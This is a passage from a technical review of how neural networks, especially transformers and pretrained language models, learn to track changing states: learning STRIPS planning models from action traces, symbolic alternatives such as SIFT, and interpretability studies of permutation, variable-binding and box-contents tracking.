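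Failed actions are a less convincing explanation. Half the actions in the training traces fail, and the training procedure hides them from later positions, so later positions can attend to only about 25 actions in a training trace of 50. Test traces have up to 200, eight times as many. But if this difference were the main problem, the sinusoidal network should already have failed on test traces of 35 or 40 actions, and its scores would be closer to 15% than to 25%.

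Strict scoring also can't be the original cause, because the stick-breaking transformer scored 99.8% on eight blocks under the same rule. But strict scoring does make the two sets of experiments hard to compare, since Sarrof and colleagues asked for only one verdict per plan. They also used long plans to choose the best checkpoint from each run, while Núñez-Molina and colleagues chose by training accuracy.

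The loss function probably made matters worse. It gives errors on inapplicable actions 999 times the weight of errors on applicable ones. To minimise this loss, a network should classify an action as inapplicable whenever it estimates more than a 0.1% chance of failure. Any drop in confidence on long traces would then make it reject applicable actions. The same bias would make true atoms look false during extraction, which removes preconditions from the planning model.

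### What the training data supply

Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe their task as learning from action traces alone. The networks never receive a full state between two actions, but they do receive a lot of other help.

Every attempted action is labeled as a success or a failure, and about half fail. Valid plans contain no failed actions, so a language model trained on them has to infer what is impossible from what is absent in the data.

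Hiding failed actions from later positions helps more than it seems to. For example, a robot might attempt to move from room 1 to room 3, then from room 2 to room 1, then from room 3 to room 2. If it starts in room 1, the middle attempt fails and it ends in room 2. If it starts in room 2, only the middle attempt succeeds and it ends in room 1. Repeating this sequence moves the robot back and forth between rooms 1 and 2, so its location depends on whether the number of repetitions is odd or even. This is the kind of toggle that makes Lights Out hard, and it arises in a well-formed domain without conditional effects. A hard-attention transformer without position encodings couldn't label such traces correctly at every length if it had to determine which attempts had failed. In training, the mask removes this problem by using the correct labels to hide failed actions. The test traces avoid it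 because only their last ordinary action can fail.

The test actions also supply the names of the atoms and their truth values at the end of each trace. Since training traces can have any length from 0 to 50, the training data includes labelled states from every stage of a random walk. The test actions make extraction possible and also improve the classifier. On eight blocks with 100 fixed starting states, adding them raised the stick-breaking transformer's accuracy on the test traces from 87.1% to 98.5%.

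The run closest to learning from actions alone used a single starting state and no test actions, so no token named an atom. The stick-breaking transformer still classified 96.1% of the test traces correctly. It can therefore learn which actions are applicable without being told what the atoms are, but this method cannot extract a STRIPS model from it without test actions.

Finally, the objects are fixed, so a network trained on eight blocks has no tokens for actions that involve a ninth. Núñez-Molina and colleagues show that replacing A and B with variables in the extracted action "stack A on B" gives a lifted schema. This step relies on the names of the actions and atoms, which are arbitrary symbols to the network.

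### Learning the rules without a neural network

Symbolic algorithms can learn lifted models from far less data. *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2024) presents SIFT, an algorithm that receives only valid traces, without atom names or failed actions. The traces must include each action's arguments. For example, "stack A on B" is the action *stack* applied to the objects A and B.

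SIFT generates candidate kinds of atom and checks each against the traces. A candidate specifies which actions affect the atom and which of their arguments it concerns. Like the counting method, SIFT assumes a well-formed domain, where adds and deletes of an atom alternate. Suppose a trace contains "pick-up A, put-down A, pick-up A", and the candidate is an atom about a block that changes only when the hand picks that block up. The two pick-ups are then consecutive changes to the same atom, so one must add it and the other delete it. The same action can't do both, so SIFT rejects the candidate. This trace doesn't rule out a candidate in which put-down also affects the atom, because adds and deletes can then alternate.

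The surviving guesses become the predicates of the learned model, and their signs become its add and delete effects. SIFT can then compute the predicates' truth values along each trace, and it takes as an action's preconditions whatever held every time the action occurred. The running time of the check grows linearly with the length of the traces.

SIFT learned Blocksworld from five random traces of about 85 actions each, all from a problem with seven blocks. These traces total about 425 actions, compared with 2.5 million in the transformers' full training set and 25,000 in the smallest one that gave a perfect planning model. The model SIFT learned passed every test on larger problems. SIFT learned 12 of 14 domains in this way. It failed on Grid and Sokoban, where random walks get stuck in dead ends and never reach much of the state space.

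The comparison gives SIFT some advantage over the transformers, because its input identifies "stack A on B" and "stack C on D" as the same action with different arguments. Núñez-Molina and colleagues point out that SIFT would be unsuitable for their grounded traces. Its running time is exponential in the number of action schemas, and on eight blocks it would have to treat each of the 128 grounded actions as a separate schema. SIFT also rejects a guess after a single contradiction, so one wrongly recorded action could eliminate a real predicate, whereas majority voting would tolerate such an error.

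An older system, LOCM, also learns lifted models from action traces, but Gösgens and colleagues call it heuristic and say it can fail even in simple domains. In their example, an action requires two atoms and deletes both. LOCM finds only one of them, because a single missing atom is enough to explain why the action can't happen twice in a row. Latplan, a neural system, starts from images instead. It learns to encode each image as a set of latent atoms and to predict how actions change them, then uses them to plan. As Gösgens and colleagues note, its models are propositional, so they don't transfer to problems with a different set of objects. The transformers' models have the same limitation.

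SIFT is limited by its need for complete arguments. The action "unstack A from B" names B, even though the state already determines which block is under A. The transformers' traces contain the same extra information, because "unstack A from B" and "unstack A from C" are different tokens, and each reveals what A was standing on. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) extends SIFT to traces that leave out such arguments. In a delivery domain, for example, the extended algorithm can learn from "drop" without being told which object the agent drops or where.

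Neural networks can also learn lifted schemas by gradient descent if they are given the states. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (Reiter, Gebler and Geffner, 2026) trains a network called DIAS on pairs of states before and after an action, together with the action's name but not its arguments. DIAS compares the two states to infer which objects were involved, and learns a probability that each lifted atom is a precondition, an add effect or a delete effect. The resulting schemas apply unchanged to larger problems. However, DIAS needs a known list of predicates and complete states, and a transformer trained on action traces receives no complete states between the start and the end.

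## What procedures do small transformers learn when trained to track a changing state?

A transformer that classifies long traces correctly may look up each atom's last write, count adds and deletes, or use some other method, and its answers alone don't show which. Researchers have looked for the method inside transformers trained on simpler tracking tasks. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025), one of the most detailed studies, lists the possible procedures in advance and tests for each. It builds on an earlier theory of how a network with few layers can track a state.

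### Shortcuts to automata

A conventional program applies actions one at a time, so 100 actions take 100 steps, but a transformer often has only a dozen layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a shortcut as a network that computes the state after each of T inputs with far fewer than T layers. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of T. The network combines actions with each other before it applies them to a state. The first round combines neighbouring actions into a single transformation, the second combines two of these to cover four actions, and seven rounds are enough for 100 actions.

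Many automata have even shallower shortcuts, with a fixed number of layers for every input length. Liu and colleagues proved this using the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which shows that finite automata can be broken into simple components, much as integers factor into primes. The automata with fixed-depth shortcuts are those that can be built using only counters that run in a cycle and memory cells that an input can overwrite.

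Liu and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best run exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length, but accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Networks trained to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even also made more errors when 1s were rarer or more common than in training, where about half the bits were 1s. This would be expected if they counted the 1s and then recalled whether that count was even, since they would have no reliable answer for counts they had seldom seen.

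### Four ways to track a permutation

Li and colleagues trained networks to track permutations, as in the balls-under-cups problem that illustrated a limit on what transformers can express. Each action rearranges three or five objects, and the network must output the arrangement after every action. They generated a million sequences of 100 actions and trained on 90% of them. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model.

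Take three cups that cover a red, a green and a blue ball, and four actions:

| Step | Action | Balls under cups 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | red, green, blue |
| 1 | swap cups 1 and 2 | green, red, blue |
| 2 | swap cups 2 and 3 | green, blue, red |
| 3 | move each ball one cup to the left, and the ball in cup 1 to cup 3 | blue, red, green |
| 4 | swap cups 1 and 2 | red, blue, green |

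The *sequential* algorithm goes through this table row by row, with one layer for each action.

The *associative* algorithm combines the actions first. Actions 1 and 2 together move each ball one cup to the left, and actions 3 and 4 together swap cups 1 and 3. One layer can work out both pairs at the same time, and the next layer combines the results. The shift to the left gives green, blue, red, and the swap then gives red, blue, green. The actions can be grouped in this way, as long as they stay in order, because a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). After layer l, each position holds the combined effect of the latest 2ˡ actions.

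A *parallel* algorithm finds the final arrangement in a fixed number of layers, however many actions there are. Such an algorithm probably doesn't exist for five objects, but it does for three, because two cyclic counts, one modulo 2 and one modulo 3, are enough to track the arrangement.

The *parity-associative* algorithm first uses parity to narrow down the possible arrangements. Any rearrangement can be built from swaps, and it is odd or even depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of them. In the example, actions 1, 2 and 4 are odd and action 3 is even, so their combined effect is odd, which leaves three of the six possible arrangements. A network can find this parity in its early layers by counting the odd actions, then determine which of the three arrangements is correct by combining actions in pairs.

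Li and colleagues predicted what probing and patching would show for each algorithm. They used probes to try to read the current arrangement, or only its parity, from each layer. For patching, they took two sequences that differed only in their first action and replaced the activations at a given layer for all positions up to some point. If information about the first action has already moved to later positions, replacing activations at only the early positions has no effect.

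| Algorithm | Share of T arrangements readable at layer l | When parity becomes readable | Stretch of positions to replace at layer l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | l/T | with the arrangement, if at all | grows by one position per layer |
| Parallel | all, after a fixed number of layers | after a fixed number of layers | the first position is enough in early layers; later, the whole sequence |
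| Associative | 2ˡ/T | with the arrangement, if at all | doubles with each layer |
| Parity-associative | 2ˡ/T | after a few early layers | doubles for a partial effect; for the full effect, the whole sequence once the network has computed parity |

### What the networks learned

Each trained network showed either the associative pattern or the parity-associative pattern. Even runs that differed only in the order of the training data could produce different patterns. Probing and patching always identified the same pattern in a given network.

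Other measurements supported the division. A probe could read parity from early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only from the last layer of the associative networks, or not at all. Some early attention heads in the parity-associative networks also concentrated on odd actions. With three objects, the clearest of these heads favoured odd actions at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in an associative network. Patching experiments added causal evidence. When the researchers replaced a medium-length stretch in the middle layers of a parity-associative network, the output often moved to an arrangement with the wrong parity, as expected if the network stores parity separately.

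Li and colleagues found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The absence of the sequential algorithm is unsurprising, because it needs a layer per action and Pythia-160M's 12 layers would run out after 13 of the 100 actions. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative for three objects, where the architecture could in theory support it. Li and colleagues also caution that the patterns they looked for are necessary signs of an algorithm but don't prove that the network implements it exactly. In the associative networks, for example, attention formed the tree that the algorithm requires, but with redundant and crossing branches.

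Both groups of networks were nearly perfect up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but the associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the parity-associative networks, parity remained correct on sequences where the full arrangement was already wrong, so the calculation that follows parity failed first. Li and colleagues also trained five networks on gradually longer sequences. All five mastered sequences of 25 actions, but when training moved on to 50, only the networks with the associative method could handle them.

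### What steers the choice

Network size had little effect on which method a network learned. GPT-2 networks split roughly evenly between the two methods. Pythia networks usually learned the associative method if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

Li and colleagues could also influence which method a network learned by first training it on a different task. Networks that first learned to predict only parity went on to learn the parity-associative method, including pretrained Pythia networks that would otherwise have learned the associative one. The researchers trained other networks to predict the next symbol in artificial documents made of the same six permutation symbols. Each document favoured some symbols over others, as an article on one topic favours certain words. These networks always went on to learn the associative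 method. Training on documents of random symbols did not have this effect.

All of these networks received the correct arrangement after every action in training, and less feedback can prevent a transformer from learning the task. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states, their transformers often failed to learn permutations of five objects, while a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every step, still succeeded. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned permutation tracking into program traces that print the state only occasionally. Transformers failed on these traces too, while some recurrent networks did well.

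### Looking up the value of a variable

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers handle many tracking tasks by treating them as retrieval, since they can re-read the whole input. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) examined how a network learns such retrieval. Each program has 16 assignments, and the network must give the value of a variable named on the final line. For example, after "k = 4, m = k, p = 7, r = m", r is 4, which a network can find by following the chain from r to m to k. Chains have up to four links, and every program includes irrelevant assignments as distractors.

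A 12-layer transformer learned this in three phases. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% with a rule of thumb that favoured the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. The rule worked because the program generator was more likely to extend long chains than short ones, and the number at the root of a long chain tends to be near the top. In the third phase, accuracy rose above 99.9%.

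To find out how the final network worked, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the root of a chain and patched in the resulting activations. When the answer wasn't on the first two lines, attention heads in the middle layers moved the number along the chain, from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program in an early layer. The network had kept its old rule and added the systematic method to it.

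This didn't show up in test accuracy on programs of the usual length. Wu and colleagues also tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later, but when it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. A plan checker could have a similar undetected rule, such as one that works only when the last action to change a precondition is a typical distance back.

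Wu and colleagues trained probes on this network to read the value of every variable after each line, and the best probe got the complete state right only 8.9% of the time. Yet when they swapped just the part of the activations that encodes numbers, the answer changed as predicted in 92% of cases. The network seems to carry the values it needs along the chains without listing all current values in one place. A planning model may therefore have a systematic way to check preconditions even if a probe for the full state fails.

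*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a simpler lookup in a small transformer that adds the values of variables. A head in the first layer attends from each number to the variable just before it, which labels the number with that variable. In the second layer, another head finds the label that matches the queried variable. This two-step pattern is called an induction head. A plan checker would also have to pick the latest of several matches. Wu and colleagues' tests vary the length of chains and the position of the answer, but they don't isolate cases where a later line overwrites a variable.

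### Why permutations are only a partial model for STRIPS

Every permutation can be undone, so no action in a sequence makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If the first of 100 actions changes, the final arrangement changes too. A network therefore has to combine all of them. For a STRIPS atom, by contrast, a network that finds the last action to add or delete the atom doesn't need to combine actions.

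The associative method would also work for STRIPS, because two actions combined, like a single action, either add an atom, delete it or leave it alone. Suppose four actions in turn leave an atom alone, delete it, add it and leave it alone. The first pair amounts to a delete and the second to an add, so together they make the atom true. Li and colleagues showed that transformers can learn this kind of pairwise combination on a harder task, so a network trained on plans might use it even though a direct lookup would be simpler.

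Parity has no general counterpart in STRIPS, but some domains have a similar property that determines part of the state. In Blocksworld, every legal action either fills the hand or empties it. A network can therefore compute whether the hand is empty from whether the number of actions so far is odd or even, without using which actions they were.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares overwriting and swapping directly. Its test problems contain a list of variables and a series of assignments. In one version, some assignments swap two variables. In another, new constants replace these swaps, so the last write determines the value, as in STRIPS. When trained on 8 to 256 assignments and asked for the final state, transformers with 275 million parameters learned overwriting at those lengths but didn't fully learn swapping. Li and colleagues'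 networks did learn permutations of five objects, perhaps because their sequences were shorter and they received feedback after every action.

The transformers' accuracy on overwriting also declined on longer sequences. The decline began just beyond the training length without position encodings, and at about ten times that length with rotary encodings. The transformers also failed on long sequences in a version where every assignment repeats the variable's initial value. Even an outdated assignment gives the right answer in that version, so difficulty in finding the latest one can't be the whole explanation. Recurrent networks made no such errors on either version, even with 64,000 assignments.

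### Has anyone found the last-write method?

To show that a network uses the last-write method, an experiment would have to rule out both counting and pairwise combination. Suppose the hand starts out holding block A, and the plan is "stack A on B, unstack A from B, stack A on B, unstack A from B, put-down A, pick-up B". The researcher prevents "pick-up B" from attending to the first "unstack". A network that counts would miss one of the two adds of "B is clear", get a total of 0 and reject the plan. A network that looks up the last write would use the second "unstack" and still accept the plan.

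The researcher can distinguish the lookup from pairwise combination with a different trace, "stack A on B, pick-up C, put-down C, pick-up B". In an associative network, the fourth position gets the first action's effect from the second position, which holds the combined effect of the first two actions. If the researcher replaces the second position's activation after the first layer with one from a run that begins with "put-down A", the verdict on "pick-up B" should change in an associative network but not in one that reads the first action directly.

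Nobody appears to have run such tests on a transformer trained on plans. The STRIPS Transformer of Núñez-Molina and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because the lookup is built into its architecture.

The flip-flop study by Liu and colleagues provides the closest evidence from an ordinary attention rule. They trained some six-layer networks with a penalty on diffuse attention, and in one of these they found a head that matched the ideal pattern exactly by attending to the most recent write at every position. Errors persisted, however. A separate one-layer network concentrated its attention on the first write when it should have used a later one. They looked only at where the heads attended, so they didn't show that the network's answers depended on the head with the ideal pattern.

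In their earlier study of automata, Liu and colleagues found a related pattern in a task where a robot moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end. Whenever the robot bumps into a wall, its position is certain, regardless of its earlier moves. Some heads in the trained network attended to the most recent bumps. Finding these bumps is harder than finding a last write in STRIPS, because the network first has to work out which moves were bumps. A move to the left is a bump only if the robot is already at the left wall.

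In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found attention heads in pretrained models that do nearly the opposite of what the last-write method requires. When a text gives a variable several values in turn, these heads favour the outdated ones. Removing them from Pythia-160M corrected 38% of the answers that had given an old value, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers corrected 9%.

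## How do language models handle facts that are added and removed?

A pretrained language model has to learn from ordinary text, rather than from lists of add and delete effects, that taking a key out of a drawer makes one fact false and leaves the others unchanged. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside such models when English sentences add and remove facts, in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They found that the models store an added fact in much the same way as a fact from the opening description, but handle a removal by suppressing the object everywhere.

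### Seven boxes

The experiments use a task that Kim and Schuster (2023) introduced in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 operations, and the model must complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Suppose the key is in Box 0, the cup is in Box 1, and the pen and the hat are in Box 2. The text continues: "Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the pen from Box 2. Move the key in Box 0 to Box 1." Box 1 now contains the cup, the coin and the key. In STRIPS terms, the operations are as follows.

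| Operation | Needs | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| put x into b | x is new to the text | x is new to the text | x is in b |
| remove x from b | x is in b | x is in b | nothing |
| move x from b to c | x is in b | x is in b | x is in c |

With 100 possible objects and seven boxes, there are 700 atoms of the form "x is in b". The generator produces only operations that are possible at that point, so the domain is well-formed. A model could therefore solve the task by finding the last operation that added or deleted each atom, or by counting each atom's adds and deletes.

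Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task because earlier evidence of state tracking was weak. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had trained a probe to read the contents of seven beakers from a model's activations, with about 75% accuracy. But most beakers were still in their initial state, and many others were empty because an instruction had just drained them. On the remaining 12% of cases, the probe's accuracy was only 3%. In the boxes task, Kim and Schuster found that only GPT-3.5 models, which had been trained on large amounts of code, could track changes without further training. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the comparison to models with public weights.

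Tang and colleagues studied three such models: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. With two worked examples in the prompt, the largest, Llama-3.1-70B, gave a box's exact contents 91% of the time after one operation on that box and 57% after seven. Most of the experiments, however, use CodeLlama-13B without examples. On texts with a single put operation, it gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually named either the objects from the description or the new one, but rarely both. The first object it named was correct in 91% of cases, and most of the analyses use only those cases. They therefore provide better evidence of how the model gets one object right than of how it compiles a complete list.

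### Does the model keep a running state?

A model that kept a running state would have the contents of all seven boxes available before the question named one. Tang and colleagues tested for this with linear probes on the activations at the last word of the prompt, "the". Each probe in one set had to determine which box, if any, held a particular object. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer of CodeLlama-13B, where guessing would give 12.5%. Probes in a second set, which only had to determine whether an object was in the box named in the question, reached nearly 90%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the facts about a box only after the question names it.

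The 90% is only slightly better than the score of a probe that always answered "no", which would be right about 86% of the time because a mentioned object is in the queried box only about one time in seven. Tang and colleagues provide a better comparison in an appendix, where they trained similar probes at the box numbers in the operation sentences. If the model updated a box's contents whenever an operation changed them, a probe should be able to read the new contents there.

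| Position of the probe (CodeLlama-13B) | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Share of the box's objects that the probe found | Share of the probe's "yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation sentence | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Last word of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows have almost the same accuracy, but the probe at the last word identifies the box's contents far better. This supports the conclusion that the model assembles the contents at the end.

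Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, using stories in which people carry objects between rooms. A linear probe at the end of each sentence gave the correct location of an object only 42% of the time. Liu then trained a decoder to estimate where each person was and who held each object, carrying these estimates from one sentence to the next. A fixed rule placed each object with its holder, or left it where it was if nobody held it. This decoder was right 98% of the time, and 97% when it could use only the sentences so far. The decoder can apparently read each event from the activations, but it does the updating itself. Its high score is therefore not evidence that the language model keeps an updated state.

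A model could also apply the relevant operations only after the question appears, one at a time in successive layers. Probes for the queried box's earlier contents should then peak in accuracy at earlier layers than probes for its final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such progression in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. Both kinds of probe peaked at about the same layers, though probes for the earlier contents were less accurate.

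This result is evidence against step-by-step processing, but not clearly against the pairwise combination that Li and colleagues found in networks trained on permutations. Combining seven operations in pairs takes only three rounds, and the intermediate results would be combined effects, such as "adds the coin and removes the cup", which a probe for the box's earlier contents might not detect. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models differ from those networks because the operations name the objects, which lets the model look up the answer directly.

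Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, report the same delay in four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each text describes three boxes with one object each, then a swap of the contents of two boxes, and ends with a question about one box. Replacing the activations at the end of the swap sentence with those from a different text mainly affected the answer about one particular box. Doing the same at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about. If the models had updated all the boxes immediately after the swap, patching at the earlier position should have affected the answer for every box.

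### Finding an added object

To answer the question, the model has to connect the box number with an object that may be many sentences back. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that does this when the text contains no operations. Suppose the text includes "the cup is in Box 1" and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The circuit has four stages:

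1. Heads at the first "1" collect information about the phrase it belongs to, including where in the list the phrase comes.
2. Heads at the "1" in the question attend to the earlier "1" and copy this position.
3. Heads at the last word of the prompt fetch the position from the question's "1".
4. Other heads at the last word use the position to attend to "cup", and raise the probability of that word.

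The model kept its full accuracy of 66% when only these heads worked normally and each of the others was replaced with the average activation. Accuracy was zero when the same number of randomly chosen heads were kept instead.

The later stages pass along a position, not the word "cup". Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call this kind of retrieval a lookback. The model stores a payload, such as a word it may need later, next to an address. A copy of the address, called the pointer, reaches the position where the model has to answer. An attention head there compares the pointer with the stored addresses and fetches the payload next to the one that matches. In STRIPS Transformer terms, the pointer supplies the query, the address the key and the payload the value. The researchers suggest that models learn this because they process the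 text before the question, so labelling information for later use is more efficient than preparing every possible answer.

A patching experiment on Llama-3-70B shows the pointer. The model read a story that mentioned coffee and beer, and the correct answer to a question about it was "coffee". The researchers replaced activations at the end of the prompt with those from a second story, where the answer was "tea". When they did this at a layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The copied activation contained the position of the correct drink in the second story, and beer had that position in the first. After layer 56, the same procedure produced "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word by then.

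Tang and colleagues found the same four stages for objects that a put sentence adds. They traced one circuit for objects from the opening description and another for added objects. The two circuits share many heads in the last two stages but few in the first two. Even so, replacing the first-stage heads of one circuit with those of the other preserved much of its accuracy. Both circuits also pass positions through nearly the same directions in activation space. The model therefore represents an add effect in the same form as a fact about the starting state, much as the STRIPS Transformer treats the starting state as a series of actions that add atoms.

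Models can also link a box to its contents by means other than position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters on lists of associated items, such as people and the foods they love. In one model, given a list of 20 groups, position determined the answer for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There the model relied more on two other mechanisms, one that uses the word in the question to find its partner and one that points directly to the answer. A last-write lookup has to determine which of two matching sentences came later, so if positions are blurred in the middle of a long text, the model could confuse nearby operations.

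### Suppressing a removed object

Removal is harder to study because a model succeeds by not producing a word. Tang and colleagues compared the score that CodeLlama-13B gives each object with and without a removal sentence in the text. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects, but it raised the removed object's score much less, so that object dropped in the ranking. The object also dropped, though by less, when the sentence removed it from a box other than the one in the question. Most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they checked showed the same tendency, including some without special training on code.

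To find where the model records a removal, the researchers trained 700 probes, one for each atom, to classify the atom as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". In the sentence "Remove the pen from Box 2", probes could read the removal at both "pen" and "2". They were more accurate at the box number, although accuracy there declined as the text got longer. The information about a removal also stays within its own sentence, since probes trained to read earlier removals from later sentences had close to chance accuracy.

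The next step was to test which mark the model uses. Let h be the activation at one of the two words, and W the matrix whose rows are the probe's weight vectors. Tang and colleagues replaced h with its projection onto the null space of W,

h′ = h − W⁺Wh,

where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W. This subtracts everything the probe can read, so that Wh′ = 0, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They did this at one layer at a time and let the model continue. If the model uses the mark, it should name the pen again and still name the other objects in the box.

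Erasing the removal mark at "pen" in an early layer brought the pen back into the model's answer. Erasing it at "2" did not, even when the researchers erased it in many layers at once or pushed the activation towards "exists". The probes were therefore more accurate at the box number, where the information had no detectable effect on the answer. For put sentences the result was nearly the reverse, as erasing the "exists" mark worked best at the box number. A move sentence has both a removal mark on the object and an "exists" mark on the box that receives it.

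The removal mark applies to every box because it is placed at the word "pen", which comes before "from Box 2". The causal mask prevents an activation from depending on later words. At that point the model may have looked up where the pen was, but it hasn't yet processed the name of the box in the sentence, so the mark can't be specific to that box. Tang and colleagues always put the object first, so their experiments don't show whether the model would handle "From Box 2, remove the pen" differently.

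How the mark leads to suppression at the end of the prompt is unknown. Tang and colleagues patched the entire removal sentence to test whether the mechanism works by position, as the circuit for added objects does. The answer changed as predicted in at most about 15% of cases.

### Three predicted failures

Suppressing a removed object everywhere always works in the original task, because no two boxes contain objects with the same name and removed objects never return. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of text in which this strategy should fail. They counted a failure when the model left out the object as if the removal applied everywhere. In the failed cases, they erased the removal mark and counted how often the model included the object again.

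| Test | Failures, 13B | Failures, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box: the hat is in Box 3, the text removes it from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Same-named objects: Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, the text removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Re-introduced object: the text removes the peach from Box 1 and puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

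The test with same-named objects is the most convincing. Failure rates are highest for removal from the wrong box, but that instruction is impossible to follow, and a reader might assume that the writer meant Box 3. In the test with same-named objects, the instruction to remove the pill from Box 0 is valid and clearly leaves the other pill in place.

Some of the failures may have other causes. CodeLlama-13B often leaves out objects even in simpler texts, and Tang and colleagues don't report how often it would omit the pill if the text contained no removal. The repairs suggest that the mark caused many of the failures, because erasing it brought the object back in almost three quarters of the failed cases. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic, since they come from whichever layer worked best. The 50% rate for re-introduced objects in the larger model is very weak evidence, because that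 model failed on only 1% of 300 texts, or about three.

The larger model failed less often on all three tests, but the improvement was uneven. It almost always recognised that an object had come back but still removed the wrong pill in about a quarter of cases. Size may not be the only reason for the improvement, since the models also differ in training.

### Add and delete effects in the boxes

Put works like an add effect and removal like a delete effect, but only the add effect is tied to a particular box in the way STRIPS requires. In STRIPS, removing the pill from Box 0 has the delete list

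{the pill is in Box 0}.

A mark on the object behaves more like

{the pill is in Box 0, the pill is in Box 1, …, the pill is in Box 6}.

The STRIPS Transformer avoids this error because its head for "the pill is in Box 3" ignores the removal from Box 0. Both networks look up facts in the earlier text as needed, without storing a complete state. But the language model's removal mark matches only the object, while a correct lookup must match both the object and the box.

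The mark can also override a later put, as the 13B model's failures on re-introduced objects show. Tang and colleagues say the model fails because it ignores the order of the operations. But in their example the peach leaves Box 1 and goes into Box 0, so the two operations affect different atoms, and a model that tracked each atom separately would answer correctly without using the order. Returning the peach to Box 1 would be a stricter test, because the same atom would be true, false and true again. Counting and last-write lookup would still give the right answer, but a permanent mark on the peach would not.

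Confusing atoms that share an object would be a serious problem in Blocksworld. "Stack A on B" deletes "B is clear" but leaves "B is on the table" true, so a removal mark attached only to B wouldn't show which fact was deleted. The same confusion could lead a plan checker to reject valid actions. If a plan removes the pill from Box 0 and then moves the pill in Box 3 to Box 1, both actions are applicable, but a checker that relied on the removal mark might reject the second because it treats every pill as gone.

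Even the effect of "put" is not entirely specific to the box it names. Putting an object into a box other than the queried one also raised the object's score considerably, though less than putting it into the queried box. The models seem to combine a box-specific lookup with a general tendency to name objects mentioned in the text.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have run the three failure tests on a model released after Llama 3.1 (2024). Oh and Demberg's results on newer models support the finding that the model resolves changes when it reaches the question, but they tested only swaps and left put and remove for future work. The 70B model failed less often, which suggests that current, much stronger models may also make fewer of these errors.

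Models can track objects well when nothing disappears. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) uses short stories in which people carry up to four objects between up to four places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were close to perfect, while human readers were right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on how they answered. A model with 410 million parameters matched human readers when the researchers only compared the probabilities of right and wrong answers. But these stories always give an object a new location when it leaves the old one, and the questions ask where the object is, so a model that fails to remove the old location can still answer correctly from the latest one. Long series of changes remain harder. *WMIP* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as updates accumulate if models have almost no room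 to write down intermediate steps.

*Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) examines a closer equivalent of deletion in eight models from four families. In its dialogues, a user states a preference, such as a day for a booking, and later changes it. In STRIPS this would delete one atom and add another. After the change, a probe could still identify the old value at its original mention about 87% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This result alone is unsurprising, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from changing the representations of earlier ones.

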